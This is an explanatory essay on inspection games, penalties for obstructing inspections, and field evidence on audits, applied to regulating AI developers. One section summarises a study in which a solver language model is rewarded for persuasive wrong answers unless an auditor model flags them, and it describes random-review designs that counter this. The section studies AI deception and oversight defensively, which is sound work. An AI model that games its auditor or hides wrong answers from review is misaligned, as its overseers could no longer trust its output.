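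Committing to an enforcement plan in advance isn't always best. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* considers cases in which enforcement can repair the harm after a violation. An enforcer may then prefer to wait and respond to the amount of violation it sees. Which approach is better depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. A regulator that has committed every inspector to a random schedule has nobody to send when a whistleblower calls, so it would be sensible to commit part of the budget and keep the rest in reserve.

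### When inspections run out

In the simple game, each occasion is separate, but a real regulator has a limited number of inspections to spread over a year, and the developer can count them. Von Stengel mainly studies this longer game, in which the threat comes from the inspections the regulator has not yet used.

Suppose a regulator has one inspection to use over four quarters, and a developer wants to violate once. The gain is still $10 million and the fine $100 million. Under von Stengel's solution, each of the first three quarters has a 1 in 13 chance of being the one with the inspection, and the last has a 10 in 13 chance. The developer complies until the inspection has happened, then violates in a later quarter. It can do this whenever the inspection falls in one of the first three quarters, so it violates without being caught in about 23% of years.

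In this game, a regulator that uses its one inspection early, perhaps to look active, leaves the developer free to violate the rules for the rest of the year. If the regulator always waits until the last quarter, the developer will learn the pattern and violate in January. The regulator therefore has to make violations slightly risky for the developer in the early quarters, while holding its inspection in reserve for most of the year.

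The result depends on inspectors detecting only what is happening when they visit. An auditor who can examine the whole year's records is much harder to wait out, which is a reason to make developers keep records. But some conduct leaves few traces, and a developer that knows the date of its annual audit could still schedule its riskiest work around it.

### The same game between AI models

In a paper that first appeared in May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton apply the inspection game to the training of AI systems. One language model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to have the answer checked. Rewards during training replace profits and fines. The models need not think about rewards, because an "incentive" here means only that training makes some behaviour more likely.

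The solver gains g from a persuasive wrong answer and loses reward F if an audit exposes it. In equilibrium, the auditor calls for an audit with probability g/F, as before. If the auditor faces no penalty for false alarms, the solver misbehaves at a rate of c/d, where c is the cost of an audit and d is the auditor's reward for a catch. So a harsher penalty for the solver produces fewer audits and no better answers. Agarwal and colleagues credit this result, known as the "paradox of penalties", to Tsebelis.

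Their version does add a cost for false alarms. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an audit costs 1 and a catch earns 20, so the solver misbehaves 5% of the time. If the auditor also loses 5 whenever it audits a good answer, it becomes more reluctant to audit, and the solver's misbehaviour rises to 24%. A regulator that politicians attack every time it investigates an innocent company would face a similar cost.

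In theory, no fixed set of rewards made both models behave well, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training. The solver wrote programs or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that exposed a bug. After each round of training, a separate algorithm picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well. The share of all samples in which the solver offered a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards it ended at about 60%, and with the solver trained alone it ended at 62.2%.

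On 400 programming problems from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained on simple fixed rewards. It improved partly by declining to answer much more often, and it solved fewer problems overall. Each method also had only one main training run, with a fairly small model, so the size of the effect could be partly luck. Programming is also an easy place to test the idea because running a program shows whether it works, whereas a regulator can't check a developer's risk assessment that way.

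The paper's proposal for random review may be more useful to regulators than the experiment. Every answer the auditor flags goes to a more expensive judge, such as a human or a structured debate between models, and so does a fixed share of the unflagged answers. The system draws that share at random after the solver and the auditor have finished, so neither model knows in advance which answers it will pick. An auditor that never flags anything can't hide the solver's mistakes, and it can lose reward for the ones it missed.

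This design implements inspector leadership in software, since the rate of review does not fall when the answers start to look good. Agarwal and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The penalty must still be large enough compared with the gain, and the process must penalize wrong answers more reliably than right ones. A government could copy the design by having a second body re-examine a random sample of the developers its auditors have cleared. The government would need to protect that body's budget in years when the body found no problems.

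## What does banning resistance add?

In the inspection game so far, an inspection always uncovers a violation. That is unlikely if the developer can keep the inspector away from the evidence. Adding obstruction to the game makes it possible to work out how large the penalty for refusal has to be, and what happens if it is too small.

### The game with obstruction

As before, a violation gains the developer $10 million (g), the fine is $100 million (F), an inspection costs $1 million (c), and uncovering a violation averts $20 million of harm (d). Suppose a developer can obstruct an inspection for $5 million (k), mostly in legal fees and staff time, and that obstruction hides the violation 80% of the time (s). The law may add a refusal penalty (R), which the developer pays whenever it obstructs, even if the violation stays hidden.

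A violator that cooperates with the inspector pays the full $100 million. One that obstructs pays, on average,

k + R + (1 − s) × F = 5 + R + 20 = 25 + R

The developer obstructs whenever this is less than $100 million, so R must exceed $75 million to stop it. In general, R must exceed s × F − k, the expected saving on the fine minus the cost of obstructing.

With no refusal penalty, an inspection costs a violator only $25 million, so the regulator must inspect 40% of the time (p × 25 = 10). An inspection uncovers only one violation in five, so inspecting a violator averts just $4 million of harm on average. Inspections break even when q × 4 = 1, so the developer violates 25% of the time.

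A refusal penalty of $30 million raises a violator's cost to $55 million. The developer still obstructs, but the regulator now needs to inspect only 10/55 of the time, or about 18%. The violation rate stays at 25% because the regulator still uncovers only one violation in five. Once the penalty passes $75 million, obstruction stops and the original results return, with inspections at 10% and violations at 5%.

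| Refusal penalty | Inspections | Violations | Refusals | Violations found | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 10% | 2% | $5 million |
| $30 million | 18% | 25% | 4.5% | 0.9% | $5 million |
| $74 million | 10.1% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.5% | $5 million |
| Above $75 million | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | $1 million |

All percentages are shares of all occasions, and the average cost again includes the harm that the regulator fails to prevent. If the ban is too weak, developers accept the penalty for refusing and keep hiding violations. The regulator saves money on inspections but loses as much through harm it doesn't prevent. A strong enough ban reduces both inspections and violations.

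The last two rows have almost the same number of inspections and the same number of violations found, but five times as many violations occur in one as in the other. Inspections and findings alone can't distinguish the two rows, but the number of refusals can, at least when refusals are visible.

These results depend on the assumption that the regulator gains only from violations it uncovers. In this simple game only violators obstruct, so the regulator can infer a violation from a refusal. If it could prevent the harm by taking the model offline because of the refusal alone, the violation rate would return to 5% even without a refusal penalty.

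A weak ban is also more useful to a regulator that has committed to an inspection rate. A $30 million penalty for refusal lowers the inspection rate needed for full compliance from slightly more than 40% to slightly more than 18%.

### Bigger fines and better cover-ups

Becker's cheapest policy was a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, pointed out that offenders can spend money to avoid being caught. Society bears that cost as well as the cost of inspections, so Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not always best.

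In the game, raising the fine for a violation can increase violations. Suppose the refusal penalty is $80 million, just enough to stop obstruction. If the legislature doubles the fine for the violation to $200 million but leaves the refusal penalty alone, obstructing costs a violator 5 + 80 + 40 = $125 million, much less than cooperating. Obstruction resumes, and the violation rate rises from 5% to 25%. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, also found that more punishment or enforcement can increase crime when offenders can avoid punishment. A legislature that raises the penalty for violations should therefore check whether the refusal penalty needs to rise too. Equal penalties, which the AI Act's equal caps would allow, are always enough to prevent obstruction if the regulator detects every refusal and actually imposes them.

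But regulators don't detect every act of obstruction. An inspector will almost certainly notice a locked door but may never learn about a deleted file. If the regulator catches one cover-up in four, the refusal penalty in the original example has to exceed $300 million, which is three times the fine for the violation itself.

A penalty of that size also gives developers a strong reason to hide the cover-up. In *Detection Avoidance*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2006) argued that this problem has no end, because each new penalty gives people a reason to conceal whatever it punishes. He cited the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which stonewalled when a court ordered it to produce emails, then did the same when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling.

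Sanchirico gives an example in which the penalty for every kind of cover-up rises from $400,000 to $1 million. Someone can spend $1,000 on hiding an earlier cover-up, which lowers the chance of a penalty for the earlier one by two percentage points but adds a one-point chance of a penalty for the new one. Each percentage point now represents $6,000 more in expected penalties. The tougher penalty therefore makes the new cover-up more attractive, because it saves an additional $12,000 and risks an additional $6,000.

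Lawmakers could in principle solve this by punishing each further layer of concealment more severely than the last, but courts could hardly tell whether someone was hiding the original violation or an earlier cover-up.

Penalties for obstruction still deter the underlying violation by making it more expensive to get away with, so Sanchirico did not conclude that they are useless. But this effect is limited, because a violator can always cooperate and pay the ordinary fine. In the game, the limit comes at $75 million, and raising the refusal penalty to $1 billion would deter no further violations.

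His preferred remedy was to make cover-ups less effective. For example, destroying documents achieves less if employees have kept copies that they can trade for lenient treatment. The game supports his view. If better record-keeping lowers the chance that obstruction succeeds from 80% to 50%, and there is no refusal penalty, the inspection rate falls to 18%, the same rate as with a refusal penalty of $30 million. But the violation rate also falls, from 25% to 10%, because each inspection uncovers more.

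Some forms of avoidance are also very hard to punish. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the examples of never creating incriminating evidence and fighting a case zealously in court. It finds that deterring some kinds of avoidance may not reduce avoidance overall. A developer that fears penalties for deleting test results might not run the test. A ban on obstruction therefore works better alongside a duty to run specific tests and keep the results. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim similarly found that regulating avoidance in advance, where feasible, reduces the incentive to engage in it.

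Another option is to reward confession. Sanchirico discusses a proposal by the economist Robert Innes to give violators who report themselves a penalty slightly below what they could expect if they hid the violation. They would then have no reason to pay for a cover-up. But skilled concealers need a larger penalty reduction than clumsy ones, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Companies may also confess to something small to divert attention from something large. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for why the violations companies disclosed under a US Environmental Protection Agency self-reporting programme were disproportionately minor.

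### Innocent companies that refuse

In the simple game, a developer that has obeyed the rules has no reason to obstruct an inspection. A real developer might obstruct one even if it has obeyed the rules, because inspectors could leak its model weights or research. Suppose a law-abiding developer expects an inspection to cost it $40 million in exposed secrets, and the regulator can't distinguish it from developers that have broken the rules.

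With no penalty for refusing, this developer pays $5 million to obstruct each inspection. Inspectors come 40% of the time, so its average cost is $2 million per occasion. Under a weak ban with a $30 million penalty, obstructing costs $35 million. That is still less than the $40 million it would lose if inspectors exposed its secrets, so it keeps obstructing, and its average cost rises to about $6.4 million. If the penalty is above $75 million, it lets the inspector in and loses the $40 million, but inspections are rarer, so its average cost is $4 million. The weak ban is the worst of the three for this developer, which pays the penalty without getting the full reduction in inspections.

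Because innocent developers sometimes refuse too, a refusal no longer proves guilt. A regulator that took every refusing developer's model offline would sometimes punish a company that was only protecting its property.

Safer inspections would help more than a lower penalty. If a secure testing room cut the expected loss from $40 million to $4 million, this developer would rather cooperate than spend $5 million on obstruction, even without a refusal penalty. A developer that still refused would look much more suspicious.

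Innocent companies may also become too careful about what they write down. Sanchirico describes employees who take no notes because they can't predict which ones might look bad later, and who then forget what they agreed to do. Similarly, AI safety engineers might not record a worrying test result that their colleagues need to know about.

### Fines for obstructing antitrust inspections

The European Commission has long dealt with companies that obstruct its antitrust inspections. In May 2006 its officials searched the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON. They could not finish in a day, so they locked the selected documents in a room and put an official seal on the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears if somebody removes it. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million in 2008, and the company lost its final appeal in 2012 (Court of Justice of the European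 Union, *E.ON Energie AG v Commission*, 2012).

In earlier obstruction cases, the Commission had increased the fine for the underlying breach, as EUbusiness explained. But if obstruction keeps the Commission from proving the breach, there is no fine to increase. A separate penalty for obstruction does not require that proof. To fine E.ON over the broken seal, the Commission did not have to show what, if anything, the company was hiding, or that anyone had broken the seal on purpose. The EU's General Court had accepted that the break was at least negligent, as Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* reported.

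The seal mattered as much as the fine because it made hidden tampering visible to inspectors. E.ON suggested that the seal might have been defective, but the Court of Justice held that a company needs evidence for such a claim. Otherwise any company could make that claim, and seals would be useless.

The fine may have been too small to deter tampering. EU law caps the penalty for breaking a seal at 1% of turnover and the penalty for an antitrust breach at 10%. E.ON's fine was 0.14% of its turnover, which implies a turnover of about €27 billion and a maximum fine for the suspected breach of about €2.7 billion. A company that expected the maximum would gain by paying €38 million to tamper with evidence if that lowered the chance of the larger fine by one and a half percentage points. The Court also compared the two penalties, but only to decide whether €38 million was too much. According to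 EUbusiness, the Commission showed restraint because this was its first fine for a broken seal.

Companies have continued to obstruct inspections. During a 2023 inspection of the fragrance company IFF, a senior employee deliberately deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The European Commission fined IFF €15.9 million (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF*, 2024). In July 2026 the Commission made a preliminary accusation that the online marketplace Temu had failed to give inspectors in Dublin basic information about its management, computer systems and records during a foreign subsidies inspection. Any fine could reach 1% of the turnover of Temu's parent company (Avcioglu, *European Commission accuses Temu of obstructing foreign subsidies inspection*, 2026).

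Mondaq's *Spotlight On Procedural Compliance* describes two cases from 2025 that involved incomplete answers to written questions. The Commission caught Eurofield, a synthetic turf company, by comparing its answers with documents that inspectors had seized. It set the fine at 0.3% of turnover, then reduced it by 30% for cooperation, to about $194,000. Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair $1.47 million for not handing over business plans. The airline had said that it made strategic decisions informally and did not document them, but the authority found that the plans existed. Ryanair said it would appeal. In both cases regulators discovered the breach only after a raid, which suggests that a regulator limited to written questions would miss many incomplete answers.

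National authorities fine companies for deleting messages too. Romania's competition council fined Philips about €1 million after an employee uninstalled WhatsApp from a work phone during an inspection (Marica, 2026, *Competition Council fines Philips Romania nearly EUR 1 million*). It announced the fine within six weeks of the inspection, while the Commission took 20 months in the E.ON case. Bulgaria's authority imposed the legal maximum for deleted emails and messages on a company suspected of joining a cartel for public IT contracts, but that maximum was under €15,000, and public contracts can easily be worth more (BNT News, *Commission on Protection of Competition Fines Company €14,747 for Obstructing Cartel Investigation*).

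This evidence doesn't show whether fines have made obstruction rarer, because a rise in cases may only mean that investigators have become better at recovering deleted messages. The low caps do suggest that companies can often obstruct an investigation and accept the fine as the price. Britain's cap was even lower until January 2025, when it rose from £30,000 to 1% of annual turnover, which is £10 million for a company with a turnover of £1 billion.

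In 2025 the Commission also consulted on new powers that would make evidence harder to hide. These would let it order companies to preserve data, inspect records remotely wherever they are stored, and summon people for interviews. Some respondents thought preservation orders would be less intrusive than raids, while others worried about the cost, according to Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids?*. Respondents also wanted remote inspections to have at least the same safeguards as physical ones, including protection for confidential legal advice. The new powers would follow Sanchirico's approach, and they would probably do more against deleted messages than another small increase in fines.

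### Refusing a breath test

Drink-driving law comes closer to the penalty that the game implies. In England and Wales, a driver convicted of failing to give a breath specimen without a reasonable excuse faces the same maximum prison sentence as one convicted of driving over the limit, and both face a driving ban of at least a year. A drunk driver therefore has little to gain by refusing, and the "reasonable excuse" defence protects people who physically can't do the test.

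American states commonly suspend the licences of drivers who refuse an alcohol test, and some make refusal a crime. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the US Supreme Court allowed criminal penalties for refusing a breath test after a lawful arrest, but not for refusing a warrantless blood test. A blood test is more intrusive, and the police could keep the sample and learn other things from it. An AI developer could make a similar argument for letting evaluators examine its model in a secured room instead of giving them a copy of the weights.

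The number of drivers these laws deter from refusing can't be judged from their design. A fall in the refusal rate after a penalty increase would be good evidence of deterrence only if the police kept testing the same kinds of drivers. If they began to stop more sober people, who have less reason to refuse, the rate would fall anyway.

### Access to Chinese audit firms

American regulators got a much clearer result when they threatened to shut companies out of US stock markets. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US, including firms in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions. Authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong had always obstructed these inspections. The Accountant explained that Chinese law required companies to keep certain business records in the country, and that state-secrets laws limited foreigners' access to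 audit papers. These reasons applied whether or not an auditor was guilty of anything.

Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. As the law stood in 2022, if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that it could not fully inspect certain auditors, the companies that used them would lose the right to trade their shares in the US. The board made its first such finding in December 2021. It counted 15 audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that had recently signed reports for 191 public companies, with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

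The Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022, after only one of the three findings. The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions for full access:

- It alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its staff would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed.
- It could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits at KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. It deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. The authorities handed over everything it asked for, on time and without redactions. In December 2022 the board withdrew its earlier finding, and no company lost its US listing under the Act for lack of access.

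The PCAOB credited the Act with this success, and the sequence of events supports that claim, though the board had an obvious interest in making it. Inspectors had never had full access before, and they got it within a year of the first finding. Eight audits are a small sample of the work behind 191 companies, though the board picked hard cases. The inspectors found numerous potential deficiencies, but these were about the type and number the board usually finds in its first inspections of a country's firms, which suggests that the mistakes hidden by secrecy were ordinary ones, at least in these audits.

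This threat was far stronger than a fine of 1% of turnover, but it would have fallen on the auditors' clients and their investors. Many clients had presumably done nothing wrong, and none could change Chinese law. The threat worked by giving the Chinese government a reason to change its position. A similar rule for AI might block a developer's models from a market if the developer's home government refused to allow inspections. This would put pressure on that government but could cut off customers who had no part in the dispute.

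The agreement also did not end the threat. The board reviews its access every year, and the 2022 decision restarted the count towards a trading ban, according to a statement by the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, published by CCH. The board has since used its powers against individual auditors. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over violations in its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

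## Do audits and inspections deter firms in other fields?

The dispute over Chinese audit papers is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat to companies' US listings. Field studies can approximate that kind of comparison. When a government randomly picks whom to inspect or warn of an inspection, any later difference between those picked and the rest is probably due to the inspection or warning. Most of these studies involve small organisations, such as villages, town halls and factories, so applying their lessons to AI developers requires some care.

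An inspection can improve a company's conduct without deterring anyone. The inspector may order repairs or notice a hazard that the managers had missed, which would help even a company that didn't fear penalties. Deterrence takes two forms. In specific deterrence, a company that has been inspected or fined behaves better afterwards because it takes the risk of a repeat more seriously. In general deterrence, other companies behave better because they have learned what could happen to them. A rule against resistance relies mainly on general deterrence, and a study that follows only inspected companies can't show whether general deterrence works.

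### Threats before any inspection

The cleanest way to test a threat is to make one and measure conduct before anyone inspects. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) did this with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Those who got letters declared more self-reported income. Auditors had not yet looked at those returns, so their corrections can't explain the increase. An audit the year before had a larger effect than a letter.

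Neither the letters nor the audits changed the figures for income that employers and banks report to the authority. People hardly cheat on that income because the authority already knows about it. This supports Sanchirico's view that making concealment harder can be more effective than raising the penalty for it.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied theft of public money in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before building began that an audit was certain.

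To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. He compared the cost of those materials and the labour with what each village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost in building, so he also built four short test roads to measure that loss. About 28% of road spending was missing in villages without the threat and 19% in villages with it. He estimates an overall fall of about eight percentage points, though one of his calculations for the roads alone gives a fall of 4.8 points, which could be chance.

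Olken credits the fall to the threat of an audit rather than to anything the auditors corrected, because villages still waiting for their first visit did about as well as those that had already had one. The government made the threat believable by sending auditors to one village in each area during construction. Each area had about four study villages, so roughly a quarter were audited early. The auditors returned to audit all the villages only after the engineers had finished measuring.

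Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or badly run tenders, which prove nothing in court. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main penalty was that auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and village heads who faced an election within two years seem to have responded most. In the inspection game's terms, the chance of an inspection rose to 100%, but inspections often led to no penalty.

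The audits also led officials to give more of the paid work to their own relatives, which the auditors did not check. They may have weakened villagers' own scrutiny too. Olken had separately tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials account for the money, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that efforts to involve villagers reduced missing spending only where no audit was coming. If the same thing happened inside an AI company, employees might raise fewer concerns because they assumed the auditor would find the problem.

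In May 2009 Brazil's federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised each one's risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) summarizes a study by Zamboni and Litschig, which found that the share of local purchasing with signs of waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, where the audit was certain, missing spending fell by about 30%. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but together they suggest that a regulator may get much of the benefit of certain inspection from a moderate risk of it.

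### After the inspectors leave

Brazil has audited municipalities by lottery since 2003. It draws their names in public, alongside the national lottery, a method similar to the roulette wheel that von Stengel recommended. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends one or two weeks checking accounts and visiting building sites. The chance of selection has averaged only 1.3% per draw.

Avis and colleagues compared municipalities in the same draw and found 8% less corruption in those that had gone through an audit before. Both groups faced the same odds of selection, so the most likely explanation is that mayors with experience of an audit took the risk more seriously, which looks like specific deterrence.

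The study can't completely rule out that audits worked by correcting mistakes, but several of its results count against that explanation. Procedural failings, such as missing documents in a purchase, did not decline, as they should have if auditors had improved town halls by teaching them the rules. Avis and colleagues also did not find that mayors had switched to different kinds of corruption or moved money to other areas of spending, as they might have done to hide it better. Using a model, they attribute 94% of the reduction in corruption to consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution or a ruined reputation. That figure depends on the model being right, but it fits the finding that a past audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by 20%, from a base of 2.6%.

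Bureaucrats working under the mayors may not have feared the audits much. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the same audits did little to change their conduct, apart from improving some management practices in highly corrupt municipalities. A company could have the same problem if its executives feared the regulator but the engineers who ran the tests did not.

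Predictable audits may also lose their effect over time. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election initially reduced corruption, but the effect faded in later rounds. Avis and colleagues note that politicians there could predict the audits, whereas Brazilian mayors could not.

The evidence on private companies comes mostly from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they had not picked. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or the companies' chances of survival.

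This study doesn't separate deterrence from correction. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Levine said a company might have improved by fixing a cited violation, learning something from the inspector or paying more attention to safety in general. He also said the method could not measure how the threat of an inspection affected other workplaces.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The researchers didn't have the list from which inspectors had drawn names, so they built their own comparison group. For that reason the US Department of Labor treats the study as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence "moderate". The same three researchers later examined a federal programme that kept its lists. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, among 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces, those selected by lottery had 3%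 fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard.

Two problems would have lowered the federal estimate. Inspectors skipped about a fifth of the workplaces they had selected and visited about a quarter of those they had not. The study also relied partly on the regulator's own data, and companies often record injuries more fully after an inspection, as Levine had warned in his testimony. It seems plausible that the true effect lies between the two estimates, which would make it useful but not dramatic.

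### News of other companies' penalties

Brazil's audits also reduced corruption in places that the auditors never visited. Each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5% if it had a local AM radio station and by 10.4% if it had local television. There was no detectable effect in municipalities without local media. Because the auditors had corrected nothing in these places, this is good evidence of general deterrence and that it depends on news.

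Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects less than 1% of the workplaces that it and its state counterparts are responsible for, so it has to rely heavily on general deterrence. In 2009 it adopted a standard rule that it would usually send a press release to local newspapers and the industry press when the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not disclose these thresholds, so companies could not aim for penalties just below them.

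A workplace with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, except that the second is more likely to end up in the newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to study how publicity affects other companies. Johnson estimated in the 2017 draft that after a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. They also had fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents, which suggests that they had become safer and not merely better at passing inspections. The exact size of the effect should be treated with some caution, because crossing the penalty threshold for press releases raised the chance of one by only 24 percentage points, according to Johnson's appendix.

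By comparison, an earlier study by Ko and co-authors found that an inspection led to 28% to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match one press release. The figure in the draft was "at least 40", so the estimate clearly depends on the method, but even 40 is a large number.

Johnson found that the press releases improved safety only in areas with strong labour unions, where workers could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The releases did not work mainly by making companies afraid of OSHA, since fear of a fine should have improved safety in areas with weak unions as well. The American Economic Association, in its summary of the study, warns that declining unions and struggling local newspapers could weaken the effect.

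Fines can also deter other companies directly. Johnson cites research by Shimshack and Ward, which found that a US environmental inspection ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants.

A less formal example, but one closer to a rule against resistance, comes from the late 1980s, when OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large factories for keeping poor records of injuries. According to Levine, the injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled. Managers elsewhere probably saw the fines and started recording more injuries, since it is unlikely that factories suddenly became twice as dangerous. The fines were not randomized, and other things may have changed at the time, but the increase is what one would expect if a penalty for concealment deterred companies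 that were never fined. Anyone who judged the policy by reported injuries would have concluded that it had failed badly.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors typically reported readings just below the limit, which suggests that they misreported deliberately.

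The researchers and the regulator then randomly chose a group of plants, assigned each an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. In the published version, Duflo and colleagues report that false claims of compliance fell substantially. The plants then reduced their emissions.

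A private auditor can't order a plant to install a filter, so the plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures. That is deterrence, although some plants may have learned something useful from a more careful audit. Honest auditors also report more violations, so recorded violations would have risen even as pollution fell.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all at once. A government that only paid auditors from a central pool, and never repeated their measurements, might improve honesty much less.

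### Twice the inspections, little improvement

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment that ran over the same period as the one on private auditors. The researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, which it had to choose at random. Compliance at those plants improved only slightly.

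In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to receive a citation. But the regulator was no more likely to catch plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit.

In the inspection game, committing to random inspections eliminates violations because every violator that the inspector visits pays a fine much larger than its gain. In this experiment, by contrast, the regulator reserved serious penalties largely for the worst polluters, according to Duflo and colleagues. An ordinary violator could therefore receive an extra inspection and a citation without having much reason to change.

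The regulator had been fairly good at choosing which plants to inspect when it had discretion. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten inspections. Using a model fitted to the experiment, not a direct test, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information and would have done even better with more reliable measurements. Random inspections are still useful because they protect against a regulator that favors its friends, and they can find violators that nobody suspected.

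The table shows how poorly the amount of intervention predicted the change in conduct.

| Setting | Interventions | Conduct | Does the study separate deterrence from correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish taxpayers | More threats of audit | More income declared | Yes, for the letters |
| Indonesian roads | Audits planned for all villages, not 4% | Missing spending down about 8 points | Yes |
| Brazilian town halls | Legal actions up 20% after an audit | Corruption down 8% | Partly |
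| Californian workplaces | More inspections | Injuries down 9.4% | No |
| US safety press releases | More publicity, fewer accident inspections nearby | Neighbours' violations down 73% | Yes |
| Gujarat's private auditors | More honest reports of violations | Emissions down | Partly |
| Indian pollution inspections | Inspections and citations more than doubled | Compliance slightly better | No |

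In most of these cases, conduct improved while overseers were doing more. Only the press releases coincided with a fall in one kind of intervention, because there were fewer serious accidents to investigate. The studies therefore offer little direct evidence on whether a regulator can keep an industry honest while rarely acting.

### What carries over to AI developers

The result on private auditors is the easiest to apply to AI. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has the same reason to please its client as one in Gujarat, and the Illinois law will let developers hire their own auditors. A state could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Repeating the auditors' measurements would be harder than re-measuring a chimney's emissions, because two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Re-checks would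 work better for narrower questions, such as whether the developer ran a required test and whether the result in its report matches the one in its records.

There are so few AI developers that a regulator could inspect every one each year, so it mostly wouldn't have to choose whom to inspect. It would still have to choose which models and records to examine, and when. Indonesian officials profited in a way the auditors weren't checking, by hiring their relatives. A developer facing a strict audit of its public models might similarly take more risks with models that only its staff use.

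News of a penalty would reach every frontier developer within hours. The manager of a small factory may not have thought about OSHA for years, so a story about a competitor's penalty is a useful reminder. AI developers don't need that reminder because their lawyers already know the law, but they don't yet know how far a new regulator will go. Its first few decisions could therefore affect their expectations a great deal. If the first inspections find violations but end without penalties, Shimshack and Ward's results suggest that the other developers won't change their behavior much.

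Employees might put pressure on AI developers as unionized workers did on American factories. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and losing several of them after a bad audit would hurt a company more than a modest fine would. But many researchers own shares in their employer, so they gain if it launches early. Factory workers had a simpler interest in safety because they were the ones who would get hurt.

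Inspections are likely to correct fewer problems in AI. A safety inspector who has seen hundreds of factories can spot an unguarded machine that the owner has stopped noticing. Evaluators of a new model usually know less about it than its developers do, and they may be looking for a kind of danger that nobody has seen before. A regulator may also hesitate to punish a violation with no precedent. Inspections would then resemble the extra visits in India, which led to many citations but little change.

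Even where audits and inspections worked, most of the problem remained. Cutting injuries by 9% is well worth the cost of an inspection when injuries are common and each harms a few people. A 9% cut in violations is much less reassuring if one violation could lead to a catastrophe. Larger penalties might deter more, since the village officials and small factories in these studies faced mild ones, but the studies didn't test penalties on the scale of the EU's fines.

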